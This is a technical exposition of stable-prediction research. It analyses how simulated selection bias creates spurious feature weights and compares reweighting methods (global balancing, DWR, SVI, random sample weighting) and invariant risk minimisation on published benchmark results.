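Kuang and colleagues apply this rule to 10% of all features and multiply the probabilities if several features are selected. With p = 10, the only selected feature is V₅. The code in *Selection bias* has the same effect, because it tests each selected feature separately and keeps only the samples that pass every test. Importantly, it also computes D from f(S) without the label noise.

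The simulation is slow because the probabilities of keeping a sample multiply across features. In the independent graph at r = 1.7, a sample with f(S) = 0 has a 27% chance of being kept if the rule applies to one feature, but only 0.5% if it applies to four, as it does with p = 40. Liu notes that the basic code is inefficient when many features are selected and supplies an equivalent generator for that case.

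Anyone implementing the generator must also decide whether n is the number of samples before or after selection. *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* defines it as the number after selection, so every environment has the same sample size.

### Selection on the label breaks the stability assumption

Matching V to Y violates the stability assumption, as Kuang and colleagues acknowledge. A calculation with one binary noisy feature shows that the first part of the assumption (V adds no information about Y once S is known) fails in all three graphs, while the second part (P(Y | S) never changes) can hold in one of them.

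Take the samples that share some value s of the stable features. Let π be the probability that Y = 1 among them before selection, and q the probability that V = 1. Before selection, V and Y are independent given s. The chance that a sample stays is therefore

a₁ = q·r + (1 − q)·(1 − r) if Y = 1,

a₀ = (1 − q)·r + q·(1 − r) if Y = 0.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of Y = 1 among the samples that remain is

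π·a₁ / (π·a₁ + (1 − π)·a₀).

In the independent graph of the 2018 recipe, q is exactly 0.5 because the threshold is the mean of the normal distribution. So a₁ and a₀ are both 0.5 and cancel, which leaves π unchanged. The selection therefore preserves P(Y | S).

In the linked graphs, q depends on s. Suppose that q = 0.8 and r = 0.85. Then

a₁ = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71,

a₀ = 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.29.

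If π was 0.5, it becomes 0.71, but in a test environment with r = 0.15 it becomes 0.29. A model that used only the stable features and had learned P(Y | S) perfectly in training would then predict the wrong label for most of these test samples.

The value q = 0.8 is illustrative. With binary parents, the highest q in the S → V recipe is 0.69, which would move π from 0.5 to 0.63. But if selection acts on several noisy features, their effects multiply. Three features that are independent given s, each with q = 0.8, would move π from 0.5 to 0.94.

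V also becomes informative about the label within each group of samples that share s, even in the independent graph. With π = 0.5 and r = 0.85, the probability of Y = 1 among the remaining samples is 0.85 if V = 1 and 0.15 if V = 0. Even a correctly specified model would therefore give V some weight, which would be correct in that environment.

Kuang and colleagues argue that controlling for S still reduces the correlation between V and Y, since S largely determines Y. This is true of most samples. If the score is high and π is 0.994, the probability of Y = 1 after selection is 0.999 when V = 1 and 0.967 when V = 0, a difference of 0.03. At a tie, the difference is 0.70. The violation is therefore concentrated in samples whose labels S does not determine, and its overall size depends on how many such samples there are.

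*Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction across Unknown Test Data* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this rule for binary labels and the 2020 rule for continuous ones. The binary experiment selects on one noisy feature, which is independent of S and equally likely to be 0 or 1. It is therefore the special case in which selection leaves P(Y | S) unchanged but V still carries extra information about the label. Both parts of the stability assumption hold in the continuous experiment.

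Continuous labels can have the same problem. *Stable Prediction via Leveraging Seed Variable* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the weights 0.8 and 0.2 and the acceptance probability |r|^(−5D), but computes D from Y instead of f(S). Y includes the random noise, so selection favours samples in which the noise moved the label towards V. At r = 2, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average label of the selected samples is about 0.31 above f(S) when V is far above f(S), and about 0.31 below when V is far below.

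They selected on Y because their method's proof relies on it. The method starts from one feature that the analyst already knows causes the label (the seed variable) and tests whether each other feature is independent of it given Y. Noisy features pass this test because selection depends on the seed variable only through Y. If selection depended on f(S) and V instead, the seed variable would influence it directly, and conditioning on Y would no longer make the seed variable and a noisy feature independent. The 2018 and 2020 methods, by contrast, have guarantees only when selection depends on the features alone.

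### Selection on the features preserves it

The other two rules depend only on S and V. Let w(S, V) be the probability of keeping a sample. Among samples with the same S and V, every sample has the same chance of staying, whatever its label, so

P(Y | S, V, kept) = P(Y | S)·w(S, V) / w(S, V) = P(Y | S).

This holds for any such w that is not zero, in all three graphs and at every bias rate.

In the second set of 2018 experiments, however, Kuang and colleagues removed the noise from the label and reduced the linear coefficients to 1 and −1. Y is then an exact function of S, so each value of S has only one possible label and P(Y | S) stays fixed under any selection rule. Comparing the two sets of experiments therefore does not isolate the effect of the selection rule.

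The rules preserve P(Y | S) but change other distributions. Kuang and colleagues describe the 2020 rule as varying P(V | S), but it also changes the distribution of S. In the independent graph at r = 1.7, the rule keeps about 27% of samples with f(S) = 0 but only 5% of those with f(S) = 2, because V is rarely large enough to be near 2. Matching V to Z has the same effect. With independent and balanced features, Zᵢ is 0 or 1 in 55% of the pool, in 80% of the samples kept at r = 0.85, and in 42% of those kept at r = 0.15. The stability assumption allows such changes, but they can make a misspecified model less accurate even if it ignores V.

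Reversing the sign of r also has different effects in different graphs. In the independent graph of 2020, this is the same as reversing the sign of V₅, so the distribution of S is the same at r = 1.7 and r = −1.7. In the S → V graph with the cubic label, V₅ and f(S) have a covariance of about 0.37 before selection. A positive bias rate strengthens this correlation, while a negative one must offset it to produce a negative correlation.

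Selection also removes one of the differences between the graphs. If V causes S and only the distribution of V changes, a model that predicts from V alone should remain reliable. None of the three rules creates such an environment, because each changes the relation between V and S or between V and Y. To test this, a researcher would have to change the distribution of V in step 2 of the recipe.

### Before selection, V has a coefficient of zero

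The 2020 features are jointly normal before selection, so the omitted term gives V no weight in a large sample, regardless of the arrow's direction.

To check this for each graph, we can regress each noisy feature on all the stable features and keep the residuals. Regressing Y on these residuals gives the noisy features' coefficients in the full regression, and those coefficients are zero if the residuals are independent of S.

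In the independent graph, the remainder is V itself, which is independent of S by construction.

In the S → V graph, the recipe sets Vⱼ = 0.8·Sⱼ + 0.2·Sⱼ₊₁ + u, where u is N(0, 1) noise. A linear regression of Vⱼ on S recovers the weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the residual is u, which is independent of S.

The V → S graph requires one more step. Take the simplified case S = V + u, where V and u are independent draws from N(0, 1). The best linear prediction of V from S is 0.5·S, so the remainder is

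V − 0.5·(V + u) = 0.5·V − 0.5·u.

Its covariance with S is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which implies independence here because the variables are jointly normal. All the features in the 2020 recipe are sums of normal draws, so the same argument applies to the full set.

This last step depends on the normal distribution. Suppose V were −1 or 1 with equal probability, u were still normal, and the label contained an S³ term that the analyst left out of the regression. The remainder would then have a covariance of −1 with S³ and a variance of 0.5, so V's coefficient would be −2. Replacing the normal draws in the V → S recipe with another distribution could therefore produce a spurious coefficient even without selection.

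In the exponential label, the term e^(S₁·S₂·S₃) grows so fast that its average before selection is infinite, so the regression has no well-defined coefficients in a large sample. If we cap the term at any fixed value, the average is finite and the coefficient of V is zero again.

With the cubic label, finite sampling adds only a small random error to the estimated coefficients. In the independent graph with p = 10 and 2,000 samples, the coefficient of a noisy feature has a standard deviation of about 0.015 around zero.

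The 2018 features are binary, so the argument carries over only partly. It holds in the independent graph, but in the S → V graph it depends on how we read step 2 of the recipe. With binary parents, each parent that equals 1 raises the probability of V = 1 by the same amount (from 0.31 to 0.50 to 0.69), and a linear regression gives V a coefficient of zero. With normal parents, the second increase is larger than the first (0.12 to 0.32 to 0.61), so V contains some information about the product of its parents. If the label were 1 exactly when both parents are 1, V would get a coefficient of 0.024, which is a real but very small effect of the graph.

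### How selection gives V its weight

The 2020 selection rule makes V follow f(S), including the part that the linear model omits. In the independent graph, the average of V in the pool is zero for every value of f(S). After selection at r = 1.7, the average is about 0.8 among samples with f(S) = 1 and about 1.6 among those with f(S) = 2. The remainder of V is no longer independent of S, because it contains part of the nonlinear term. The linear model can reduce its training error by giving V a positive coefficient.

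If selection were so strong that only samples with V = f(S) remained, a linear model could predict Y from V alone, with a coefficient of 1 and no error except the label noise. In an environment where r has the opposite sign, V would equal −f(S), so the same model would predict −f(S) for every sample.

Under the 2020 rule, a large-sample regression therefore gives V weight only if the data are selected and the model is misspecified. This is why *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* adds a product term to the label. The arrow between S and V can still affect the size of the coefficient, since selection starts from a different joint distribution in each graph.

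## What experiments on the simulated data found

The methods in this section try to remove the link that biased selection creates between noisy features and the omitted part of the rule, usually by weighting some samples more than others. Several made predictions much more stable on the 2018 and 2020 datasets. But reweighting reduces the effective sample size, and on a later dataset with strongly correlated stable features it did worse than ordinary least squares.

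### Why independence removes the weight of V

Suppose we weight the training samples so that all the features become independent of one another. In a linear regression on uncorrelated features, each coefficient depends on only one feature:

coefficient of V = Cov_w(V, Y) / Var_w(V),

where the subscript w means that we compute the quantity with the weights. If the weights depend only on the features, the average label given the features is still f(S). V is now independent of S, so it is also independent of f(S), and the covariance is zero. This holds even if f is nonlinear and the regression is linear. The direction of the arrow between S and V doesn't matter either.

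*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The paper defines the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set of features that predicts the average label as well as all the features together. In the simulations, this set is S. Weighted least squares gives every feature outside the set a coefficient of zero, for any weights that make the features independent.

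The theorem has demanding conditions. It assumes infinitely many samples and weights that achieve complete independence. Every combination of feature values must have a positive probability density, because reweighting cannot add a combination that never occurs. The training and test data may differ only by covariate shift and must cover the same range of feature values.

For stable features, Xu and colleagues prove something weaker, namely that some independence-producing weights give them nonzero coefficients. Others may not. Suppose that Y = S₁·S₂·S₃ and that the weighted features are independent with mean zero. Then

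E[S₁·Y] = E[S₁²]·E[S₂]·E[S₃] = 0,

and the same is true of S₂ and S₃. The regression would ignore all three features that determine the label. The 2020 recipe avoids this problem because its rule also has a linear part.

### Global balancing on all three graphs

The 2018 method, global balancing, adapts a technique for estimating the effect of a treatment. Researchers who compare treated and untreated people often reweight them until both groups have the same average age, income and so on. Kuang and colleagues treat every feature in turn as if it were the treatment:

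1. Split the samples into those in which the chosen feature is 1 and those in which it is 0.
2. Compute the weighted average of every other feature in both groups, and add up the squared differences.
3. Repeat this for each feature. The total is the imbalance.
4. Search for weights that keep the imbalance low, while fitting a weighted logistic regression (a standard model for binary labels) to the same samples.

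Penalties stop the weights from becoming too uneven and the coefficients from becoming too large.

The deep version adds an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the features into a shorter list of numbers from which it can approximately reconstruct them. The algorithm balances the compressed features and uses them in the logistic regression. Kuang and colleagues expected the shorter list to be easier to balance without extreme weights, and the nonlinear compression to be able to capture products of features that plain logistic regression misses.

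Their guarantee of exact balance requires every possible combination of features to appear in the training data. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and their largest datasets had 4,000 samples. They acknowledge that exact weights are unavailable in such cases, but argue that approximate weights still reduce the correlations.

They also derive a formula for the imbalance when combinations are missing, which reaches its maximum once half of the combinations are absent. This maximum is better read as a worst case, since a well-chosen set of fewer than half the combinations can be perfectly balanced. For example, the template in *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction*, described below, contains only 128 of the 1,024 combinations of ten features and has an imbalance of zero.

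Kuang and colleagues compared logistic regression with and without balancing, and with and without the autoencoder. They plotted the root mean squared error (RMSE) against the bias rate of the test data. The table shows what they varied in the training data.

| Graph | Selection by whether V matches Y | Selection by whether V matches a function of S |
|---|---|---|
| S and V independent | Sample size, number of features, bias rate | Sample size |
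| S → V | Sample size | Sample size |
| V → S | Sample size | Sample size |

In the independent graph, both versions without balancing gave large weights to noisy features and were unstable across environments. Balancing made each version more stable, and the deep balanced version had the lowest and steadiest error. Its advantage was greatest when samples were few relative to the number of features and the strength of selection.

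The ranking was the same in the S → V and V → S graphs under both selection rules. It also held when selection on the label violated the stability assumption, although the method has no guarantee in that case.

However, all four models are variants of logistic regression, and Kuang and colleagues did not include one with the correct product terms. The experiments show that balancing improves a misspecified model, but not how close the balanced model comes to a correctly specified one.

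On one dataset from the independent graph, with 2,000 samples and 20 features, gradually increasing the penalty on imbalance at first reduced both the average error and the stability error. Beyond a certain point, the stability error continued to fall but the average error slowly rose, because the algorithm was now prioritising balance over prediction.

### Interactions that global balancing misses

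Global balancing compares features two at a time, so it can miss a link between a noisy feature and a product of stable ones. Consider a dataset with four equally common combinations, in which V is 1 whenever S₁ and S₂ are equal:

| S₁ | S₂ | V | Label, S₁·S₂ | 0.5·S₁ + 0.5·S₂ + 0.5·V − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

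Any two of the three features are independent, so the imbalance is already zero with equal weights. Yet a linear regression can predict the label perfectly by giving V a coefficient of 0.5. In another environment where V was 1 whenever S₁ and S₂ differed, every prediction would be off by 0.5.

*Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* reports this problem in simulated data with ten independent binary features. After global balancing, the noisy feature V₅ was no longer correlated with the stable features, but it was still correlated with the omitted product S₁·S₂ and with the label.

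The paper's alternative, balanced subsampling, comes from the design of experiments. An experimenter who wants to study ten factors, each with two settings, may not be able to afford all 1,024 combinations. A fractional factorial design is a smaller set of combinations in which the factors are still balanced. The paper uses a design with 128 rows in which any four columns contain all 16 possible combinations eight times each. Statisticians call this resolution 5. (The four-row dataset above is also a fractional factorial design, but only of resolution 3, which is too low to separate V from the product.)

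The algorithm uses the design as a template for choosing samples:

1. For each row of the template, look for a training sample with exactly that combination of features, and keep it.
2. If some rows have no match, swap the columns of the template and try again.
3. If no arrangement matches completely, use the subset with the lowest score on a measure of remaining dependence, which gives simple dependencies more weight than complex ones.
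4. Fit an ordinary linear or logistic regression to the chosen samples.

With a complete match, each feature is uncorrelated with every product of up to three others. This includes the omitted term in the experiment.

The experiments with continuous labels trained models on 2,000 samples selected at r = 2 and tested them at ten bias rates from −3 to 3. Balanced subsampling estimated the coefficients more accurately than least squares and global balancing did, and its predictions were the most stable. The experiments with binary labels used four training bias rates between 0.15 and 0.85. Using V₅ helped logistic regression and global balancing when the test bias rate was close to the training one, but both became unstable when the two rates were far apart. The error of balanced subsampling stayed low throughout, and its advantage grew as the training bias rate moved away from 0.5.

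These results are unlikely to extend to many more features. With ten balanced, independent features, a dataset of 2,000 samples contains each combination about twice on average. With 20 features, a given combination would appear in about one in 500 datasets of that size, so usually none of the rows in a 128-row template would have a match.

### Decorrelated weighting against least squares

Kuang and colleagues extended reweighting to continuous features in 2020 with decorrelated weighting regression (DWR). The algorithm starts with equal weights and coefficients of zero, then alternates between two steps:

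1. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum of the squared covariances between all pairs of features, while also fitting the regression well.
2. Adjust the coefficients to reduce the weighted squared error of a linear model.

Many sets of weights can remove the covariances, so a further penalty favours weights with low variance. Another penalty discourages large coefficients, as in LASSO.

The most detailed results are for the independent graph with the cubic label. The table shows the results for 2,000 samples, 10 features and a training bias rate of 1.7. Each coefficient error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true linear coefficients.

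| | Least squares | DWR |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient error, stable features | 0.887 | 0.581 |
| Coefficient error, noisy features | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Average error (RMSE) | 0.514 | 0.473 |
| Stability error | 0.090 | 0.012 |

DWR reduced the stability error by 87% but the average error by only 8%. LASSO and ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients, did slightly worse than least squares on all four measures. Kuang and colleagues explain that LASSO worsens the problem of omitted variables by leaving out even more of them.

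Collecting more data did not help least squares. Its coefficient error for the noisy features was 0.331 with 1,000 samples, 0.332 with 2,000 and 0.338 with 4,000, as we would expect if the error comes from misspecification and selection rather than chance. Strengthening the selection by raising the training bias rate from 1.5 to 2.0 increased the stability error of least squares from 0.058 to 0.144, while that of DWR stayed near 0.01.

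With a training bias rate of 1.7, DWR did worse than least squares when the test bias rate was above 1.3, and much better when it was below −1.3. In an environment that resembles the training data, V is still a useful proxy for the omitted term, and a model that ignores V loses that information.

The average error therefore depends on how many test environments reverse the correlation. As a rough illustration, suppose half of them do, and least squares has one error in those and another in the rest. These errors would have to be about 0.60 and 0.43 to match the figures in the table. If DWR's error were 0.47 everywhere, it would be 0.13 lower than that of least squares in each reversed environment and 0.04 higher in each of the others. Least squares would then have the lower average error if fewer than about a quarter of the environments were reversed.

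DWR's advantage in stability also shrinks when there are many features. These results are for 2,000 samples and a training bias rate of 1.5:

| Features | Noisy features used in selection | Stability error, least squares | Stability error, DWR | Noisy coefficient error, least squares | Noisy coefficient error, DWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.116 | 0.014 | 0.426 | 0.260 |
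| 40 | 4 | 0.138 | 0.073 | 0.661 | 0.606 |

With 40 features, DWR reduced the stability error by only 47% and hardly improved the coefficients of the noisy features. It had to decorrelate 780 pairs of features, compared with 45 when there were 10 features, using the same number of samples. Selection also acted on more noisy features, and the table does not show how much each of these differences contributed. The improvement in average error did not shrink in the same way. It was 0.010 with 10 features, 0.043 with 20 and 0.042 with 40.

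### When reweighting does worse than least squares

*Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* tested DWR with the cubic label on stable features with a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.24 between neighbours in the 2020 recipe. The table gives the results for a training bias rate of 2.5. The paper's own method, sparse variable independence (SVI), is explained below.

| Samples | Method | Average error | Stability error | Error in the worst environment |
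|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Least squares | 0.435 | 0.084 | 0.572 |
| 1,000 | DWR | 0.586 | 0.043 | 0.676 |
| 1,000 | SVI | 0.356 | 0.020 | 0.415 |
| 2,000 | Least squares | 0.428 | 0.084 | 0.554 |
| 2,000 | DWR | 0.421 | 0.027 | 0.475 |
| 2,000 | SVI | 0.357 | 0.013 | 0.380 |

With 1,000 samples, DWR still had half the stability error of least squares, but its average error was 35% higher. Even its error in the worst environment was higher, so its stability was of little use. With 2,000 samples, the two methods had about the same average error.

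The paper attributes the poor result to a loss of effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. In the earlier example, 160 samples with equal features have a weight of 0.625 each, and 40 samples with unequal features have a weight of 2.5 each. The weights add up to 200 and their squares to 312.5, so n_eff = 200² / 312.5 = 128. If selection had left 190 equal samples and only 10 unequal ones, balancing them would require weights of about 0.53 and 10. The 10 unequal samples would then have half of the total weight, and n_eff would fall to 38.

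For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, we can calculate the cost exactly. The weights that make them independent without changing the distribution of either feature leave an effective share of

n_eff / n = √(1 − 4ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

in a large sample. This is 93% at a correlation of 0.24 and 71% at 0.4, but only 26% at 0.49. At 0.5 and above, the average squared weight is infinite, so the share tends to zero as the sample grows. A few samples with unusual combinations, such as a high S₁ and a low S₂, receive enormous weights.

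DWR does not have to go this far, because it removes only linear correlation and limits the variance of the weights. Even so, *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* reports that DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the original when there were few samples. DWR also left substantial coefficients on the noisy features, especially in the smaller datasets.

A shortage of data may not be the only reason for DWR's poor result. Correlations among stable features can help a misspecified model, and DWR removes them. When S₁, S₂ and S₃ are strongly correlated, their product tends to be high when each of them is high, so a linear model can capture part of it. Before selection, least squares would add 0.9 to each feature's coefficient, and the unexplained part of the product would have a mean square of 4.9. With perfectly independent features, the regression would add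 nothing, and the mean square in the original data would be 11.7. This difference comes from decorrelating features that could have stayed correlated, and more data would not remove it. It must be smaller after selection, which discards most samples with extreme values of f(S).

SVI tries to decorrelate the stable features from the noisy ones while leaving the stable features correlated with one another. It does not know in advance which features are stable, so it alternates between weighting and selection:

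1. Learn sample weights with DWR's criterion.
2. Fit a weighted regression in which each feature has a probability μ of being kept, with a penalty on the expected number of features.
3. Multiply the covariance of each pair of features by 1 − μᵢ·μⱼ in the weighting criterion, and learn new weights.
4. After several rounds, keep the features whose μ exceeds a threshold and train a new model on them alone.

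If two features each have a probability of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.19, and the algorithm does little to decorrelate them. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the multiplier is 0.91.

Both parts of the method seem necessary. With 1,000 samples, selecting features without reweighting gave an average error of 0.498, which is worse than least squares. A single round of weighting and selection lowered the error to 0.374, and further rounds lowered it to 0.356. Most of the improvement therefore came in the first round, before the algorithm had used any feedback about which features were stable.

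The paper also gives a theoretical reason for combining the two. It states that if the correlations between S and V are weak enough, the probability that LASSO selects the right features approaches 1 as the sample grows, even if S and V are not completely independent. But the proof holds only if V is also uncorrelated with the omitted term. In the earlier example, V = (S² − 1) + u is uncorrelated with S but still has a coefficient of 0.5 in a large sample. The theorem requires a LASSO penalty that becomes negligible as the sample grows, and such a penalty would not remove V.

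Linear decorrelation is not enough when a small neural network has to predict the output of a larger one, so for those experiments the paper used a method called SRDO to obtain the weights. SRDO resamples each feature separately, which produces artificial data with independent features. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the artificial data from the original data, and derives the weights from the classifier's output. With 25,000 samples and a training bias rate of 2, the average errors were:

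| Method | Average error | Stability error |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| The same, with SRDO weights | 0.231 | 0.090 |
| Feature selection without reweighting | 0.176 | 0.048 |
| Feature selection with SRDO weights | 0.126 | 0.002 |

Here, unlike in the linear experiments, feature selection helped considerably even without reweighting. SRDO alone helped only a little, despite the much larger sample.

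### What the experiments cover in the two directed graphs

Most of the exact figures above come from data in which S and V are independent before selection, including those from the main DWR table and the experiments on balanced subsampling and SVI. Kuang and colleagues put the DWR results for S → V and V → S in an online appendix, and the paper itself has no numbers for either graph.

*Covariate-Shift Generalization via Random Sample Weighting* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested DWR on the S → V graph. Its data recipe keeps the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the 2020 recipe but reduces the standard deviation of the noise added to each noisy feature from 1 to 0.3. A neural network generates the nonlinear part of the label.

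They also proposed a method of their own, random sample weighting. Instead of searching for one ideal set of weights, it draws many random ones and treats each weighted dataset as a separate environment. The weights depend only on the features, so the rule for the label is the same in all of them. The method then looks for a model that fits well in every environment, and draws new weights at each training step. These are mean squared errors over ten test environments:

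| Features | Measure | Ordinary training | DWR | Random sample weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Average error | 0.577 | 0.517 | 0.423 |
| 10 | Stability error | 0.442 | 0.330 | 0.075 |
| 20 | Average error | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.500 |
| 20 | Stability error | 0.391 | 0.421 | 0.172 |
| 30 | Average error | 0.588 | 0.557 | 0.416 |
| 30 | Stability error | 0.491 | 0.459 | 0.128 |

DWR reduced the stability error by only 25% with 10 features and 7% with 30. With 20 features, it did worse than ordinary training on both measures. The figures for 10 features are for a training bias rate of 2, and those for random sample weighting are for one of its two versions.

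The arrow is only one of several changes that could explain the difference from the 2020 results. The nonlinear term and the error measure are also different, and in the experiment with 10 features, selection acted on two noisy features instead of one. The low noise is probably important too, because it gives each noisy feature a correlation of about 0.9 with its main parent, compared with about 0.6 in the 2020 recipe.

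Both of these correlations are above 0.5, the point at which weights for exact independence have infinite variance. In the directed graphs, a reweighting method therefore has to remove strong correlations between S and V that exist before selection. In the independent graph, it only has to remove the correlations that selection creates between S and V, along with any among the stable features. The arrow's direction matters less here than the strength of the link, because the correlation between parent and child is the same in both directed versions of the 2020 recipe.

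Random sample weighting does not require independence, but its theoretical support is limited. He and colleagues prove that the coefficient of V varies more across the random environments than the coefficient of S, which would let the method tell them apart. They assume that the weights leave all variances and covariances of the features unchanged, and that the covariance of V with the omitted term varies more than that of S. Under the first assumption, however, the second is algebraically equivalent to the conclusion. Whether it holds for a given dataset is an empirical question, and the results in the table support it for S → V.

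There is less evidence for V → S. Of the experiments described here, only the 2018 curves and the DWR appendix cover it.

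## Simulations in which the label causes the noisy feature

The label has no effects in the three graphs of Kuang and colleagues, but real outcomes do, and these effects often end up among the features. For example, people with gum disease may buy medicated mouthwash. Their purchases help predict the disease, but how much depends on local prices and advertising. The graph is S → Y → V, where S stands for causes of gum disease such as smoking, Y for the disease, and V for mouthwash purchases.

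V is no longer a noisy feature by the definition used so far, because it adds information about the label even when S is known. The name is still useful because V's relation to the label can change between environments.

### When the best regression is unstable

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a simple example. S is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², and

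Y = S + e, with Var(e) = σ²,

V = Y + u, with Var(u) = 1.

The value of σ² differs between environments. In a large sample, a linear regression on both features gives

coefficient of S = 1/(σ² + 1), coefficient of V = σ²/(σ² + 1).

S and V are estimates of Y with errors e and u, respectively. The regression gives more weight to the more precise one. The table shows the coefficients for three environments.

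| | σ² = 1 | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| V alone | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| S and V together | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on S alone has the same coefficient in every environment. But at σ² = 10 its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the regression on both features, so any method that minimises training error will use V. If the link then reverses to V = −Y + u, the error of the regression on both features rises to about 70, while the error of the regression on S alone stays at 10. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow more extreme changes, such as setting V to one million for every example. Only a rule that ignores V has a bounded error across all such environments.

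### Why more data and reweighting do not help

The first half of the stability assumption, P(Y | S, V) = P(Y | S), fails here because V is computed from Y and so contains e, the part of the label that S cannot predict. The shift is also no longer a covariate shift, because P(Y | S, V) depends on how V is computed from Y, which can change.

The variables here are jointly normal, so the linear model is correctly specified, and 0.91 is the correct coefficient for the training environment. In the earlier examples, by contrast, V received weight because data were scarce or the model left out a term. Here, more data would only make the estimate more precise, and a neural network would learn the same rule.

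Weighting the samples to make the features independent does not remove V from the regression either. At σ² = 10, the average label given the features is 0.09·S + 0.91·V. Weights that depend only on the features leave this average unchanged, so a weighted regression returns the same two coefficients. This is consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which covers only features outside the minimal stable variable set, because V belongs to that set in this graph. Xu and colleagues identify the set with the direct causes of the label when the label noise is independent of all the features. That condition fails here because V contains the label noise e.

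The 2018 experiments that select samples by whether V matches Y already include a case of this kind. If V is a coin flip independent of S, selection gives data from the independent graph exactly the same distribution as data from S → Y → V, where V copies Y correctly with probability r.

### Comparing several training environments

An analyst cannot tell from one environment's data which feature to drop. The chains S → Y → V and V → Y → S are Markov equivalent, so the same data would fit equally well if V caused Y and Y caused S. With two environments, the analyst can look for a regression whose coefficients are the same in both, as in the first row of the table above.

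Arjovsky and colleagues explain why four existing approaches fail on their example:

- Pooling the environments and minimising the total error gives V a large weight.
- Minimising the error in the worst training environment amounts to pooling them with different weights, so it has the same problem.
- Some methods look for features with the same distribution in every environment, but the variance of S changes.
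- Invariant causal prediction looks for a set of features whose prediction errors have the same distribution everywhere, but the variance of e changes.

Their alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the features on which one predictor is optimal in every training environment at once. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

the sum over environments of [ error + λ·(slope)² ].

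The slope is the rate at which the error changes at w = 1 when all the model's predictions are multiplied by a number w. If the slope is not zero, scaling the predictions up or down would reduce the error in that environment, so the model is not optimal there. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

In the example, a model that predicts a·S + b·V has a slope of

2·{σ²·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²}.

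This can be zero for two different values of σ² only if b = 0, and then a must be 0 or 1. The error term rules out a = 0, which would predict zero for every case. Two environments are therefore enough to find the stable rule in this example.

The guarantee for linear models generally requires more environments as the number of features grows, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a guarantee for nonlinear models. In simulations with ten stable features, ten noisy features and three training environments, IRM estimated the coefficients more accurately than pooled regression and invariant causal prediction. In most cases, its error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of pooled regression.

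However, IRM has trouble with misspecified models. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that if Y = X² and X is normal with mean zero, the only linear rule that is optimal in every environment predicts zero for every case. IRM would then discard X, even though X fully determines Y. They suggest reducing the penalty when the model is too simple for the problem. This limitation matters for comparisons with the 2020 design, where the model is misspecified on purpose.

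### Six linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) turned these ideas into small standard problems. By default, each problem has five stable features, five noisy features, and three environments with 10,000 samples each.

- Example 1 is a regression problem with the graph S → Y → V. As above, the environments differ in the variance of the stable features and of the label noise.
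- Example 2 is a classification problem, cows versus camels. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% or 99% of cases, depending on the environment. The label depends only on the animal's features, but their scale is a hundredth of that of the background features, so a model needs very large weights to use them.
- Example 3 is a classification problem in which the label causes both groups of features. It moves the stable features slightly, in the same direction everywhere, and the noisy features further, in a direction that differs between environments. The stable features therefore predict the label reliably without causing it.

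The other three tests are scrambled versions of these, in which a random rotation mixes the features so that no single column of the data is stable. Shuffling the noisy features across samples for the final test removes any information they carry about the label.

The table gives the published errors, averaged over the three environments, for ordinary training on the pooled data and for three methods that compare environments: IRMv1, IGA and ANDMask. IGA penalises differences between the environments' gradients (the directions in which the model's weights would have to move to reduce the error). ANDMask changes a weight only if the direction is the same in most environments. An "oracle", trained on data in which the noisy features were already shuffled, shows what error is achievable.

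| Test | Pooled training | IRMv1 | IGA | ANDMask | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (mean squared error) | 13.36 | 11.15 | 17.47 | 10.59 | 10.42 |
| Example 1, scrambled | 13.33 | 11.06 | 17.68 | 11.24 | 10.45 |
| Example 2 (share misclassified) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, scrambled | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 (share misclassified) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
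| Example 3, scrambled | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

IRMv1 and ANDMask came close to the oracle on Example 1, but no method did on Examples 2 and 3. In Example 2, a model that used only the background would misclassify 43%, 50% and 42% of the shuffled test samples in the three environments. IRMv1 had the same error rates, so it seems not to have used the animals at all.

One reason may be how Aubin and colleagues tuned the methods. They tried 20 random settings for each and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data, in which the noisy features were still correlated with the label. This favors settings that let the model use those features.

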